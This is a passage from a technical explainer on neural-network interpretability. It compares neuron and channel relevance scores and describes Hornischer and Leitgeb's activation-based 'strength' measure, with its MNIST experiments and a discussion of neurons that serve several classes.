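| Effect of removing both sets | 0.043 | 0.344 |
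| Sum of activations | 0.001 | 0.162 |

For channels, joint relevance was the only score with much predictive value. For clusters, it was only slightly better than the other scores, perhaps because a large cluster's own relevance already includes much of what passes through the pair. Because of the z+ rule, pairs that work by inhibition may be missing from the top of the list.

These explanations are for single images, and the averages measure how well the scores worked, not which pairs matter for a class. A class-level result would require averaging each pair's joint relevance over many images of the class. That is straightforward for channels, which are the same in every image. It is harder for clusters if they are computed separately for each image, because the third cluster in one image may not correspond to the third in another.

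### Scoring neurons without propagation

Hornischer and Leitgeb, in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, score neurons for whole classes from the start. They record a neuron's activation on a set of labelled inputs and treat the list as evidence about which input the network has received. An activation of a multiplies the probability of that input by exp(a), before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. The neuron's strength for a class is then

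D = ½ log (odds of the class after the update / odds before)

If every input starts with the same probability, this simplifies to

D = ½ log (mean of exp(a) over the class / mean of exp(a) over all other inputs)

A positive strength means the neuron tends to be more active on inputs from the class than on other inputs. The method needs only forward passes, and the same activations can be used to compute strengths for every class.

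However, it doesn't measure the neuron's effect on the class score. With (1, 2) as the only class A input and (2, 1) as the only class B input, a neuron's strength for A is half the difference between its two activations. For g1 this is ½(3 − 7) = −2, so g1 counts as evidence against class A even though its weight to A is positive and it contributes +6 to zA on (1, 2). Both results are correct, because a high activation in g1 suggests that the input belongs to class B but still raises A's logit.

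Strength, unlike relevance, also changes if we rescale a neuron's weights without changing what the network computes. Making h1's activations ten times larger in this way changes its strength for A from −1 to −10.

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on LeNet, a small convolutional network, using 1,024 MNIST test images. Strengths were fairly low in early layers and higher in later ones. Training images gave higher strengths but the same overall pattern. Three networks trained from different random starts all had accuracy above 99%, but the hidden neurons with high strengths for the digit 3 differed between them. A class-level ranking therefore applies to one trained network, not to every network with the same design.

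They also changed activations in a hidden layer of 128 neurons. For each image of a given digit, they took the 20 neurons with the most negative strengths for that digit and replaced each activation a with m − 3a, where m is the neuron's mean. The prediction changed every time for nine of the ten digits. They then tried to make the network classify images of other digits as a chosen digit, by replacing the activations of the chosen digit's 20 strongest neurons with m − 5a. This is harder because only one prediction counts as success, and it worked about 60% of the time for seven of the digits.

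The second result is good evidence that the strengths identify neurons that affect the answer. The first is weaker, since changing 20 neurons at once could disrupt many predictions, and Hornischer and Leitgeb don't compare the chosen neurons with random ones. Some of the replacement values may also be negative, which a ReLU cannot output.

### Neurons that serve several classes

A neuron can rank first for a class without being specific to it. On both (1, 2) and (2, 1), g1 has the highest relevance for class A and for class B. If we ranked neurons for class A alone, we might change g1 to affect that class, but the change would affect class B as well. Before editing a neuron, it is best to score it for every class and measure how removing it changes the accuracy of each one.

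A neuron may contribute to several classes because it detects a feature they share, such as fur, or because it is polysemantic, meaning it responds to unrelated features. The scores alone don't distinguish these cases, but CRP can help. If the examples and heatmaps for the classes show the same feature, the classes probably share it.

A single class score can also hide how specific a neuron is. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of each digit, and a neuron has an activation of 4 on every 3 and zero on everything else. Its strength for 3 is 2. If it also has an activation of 4 on every 8, its strength for 3 falls to 1.03, because the 8s count among the other inputs. A neuron with an activation of 2.06 on every 3 and zero on everything else has the same strength. The two neurons would tie in a ranking for 3, and only their scores for other digits would distinguish them.
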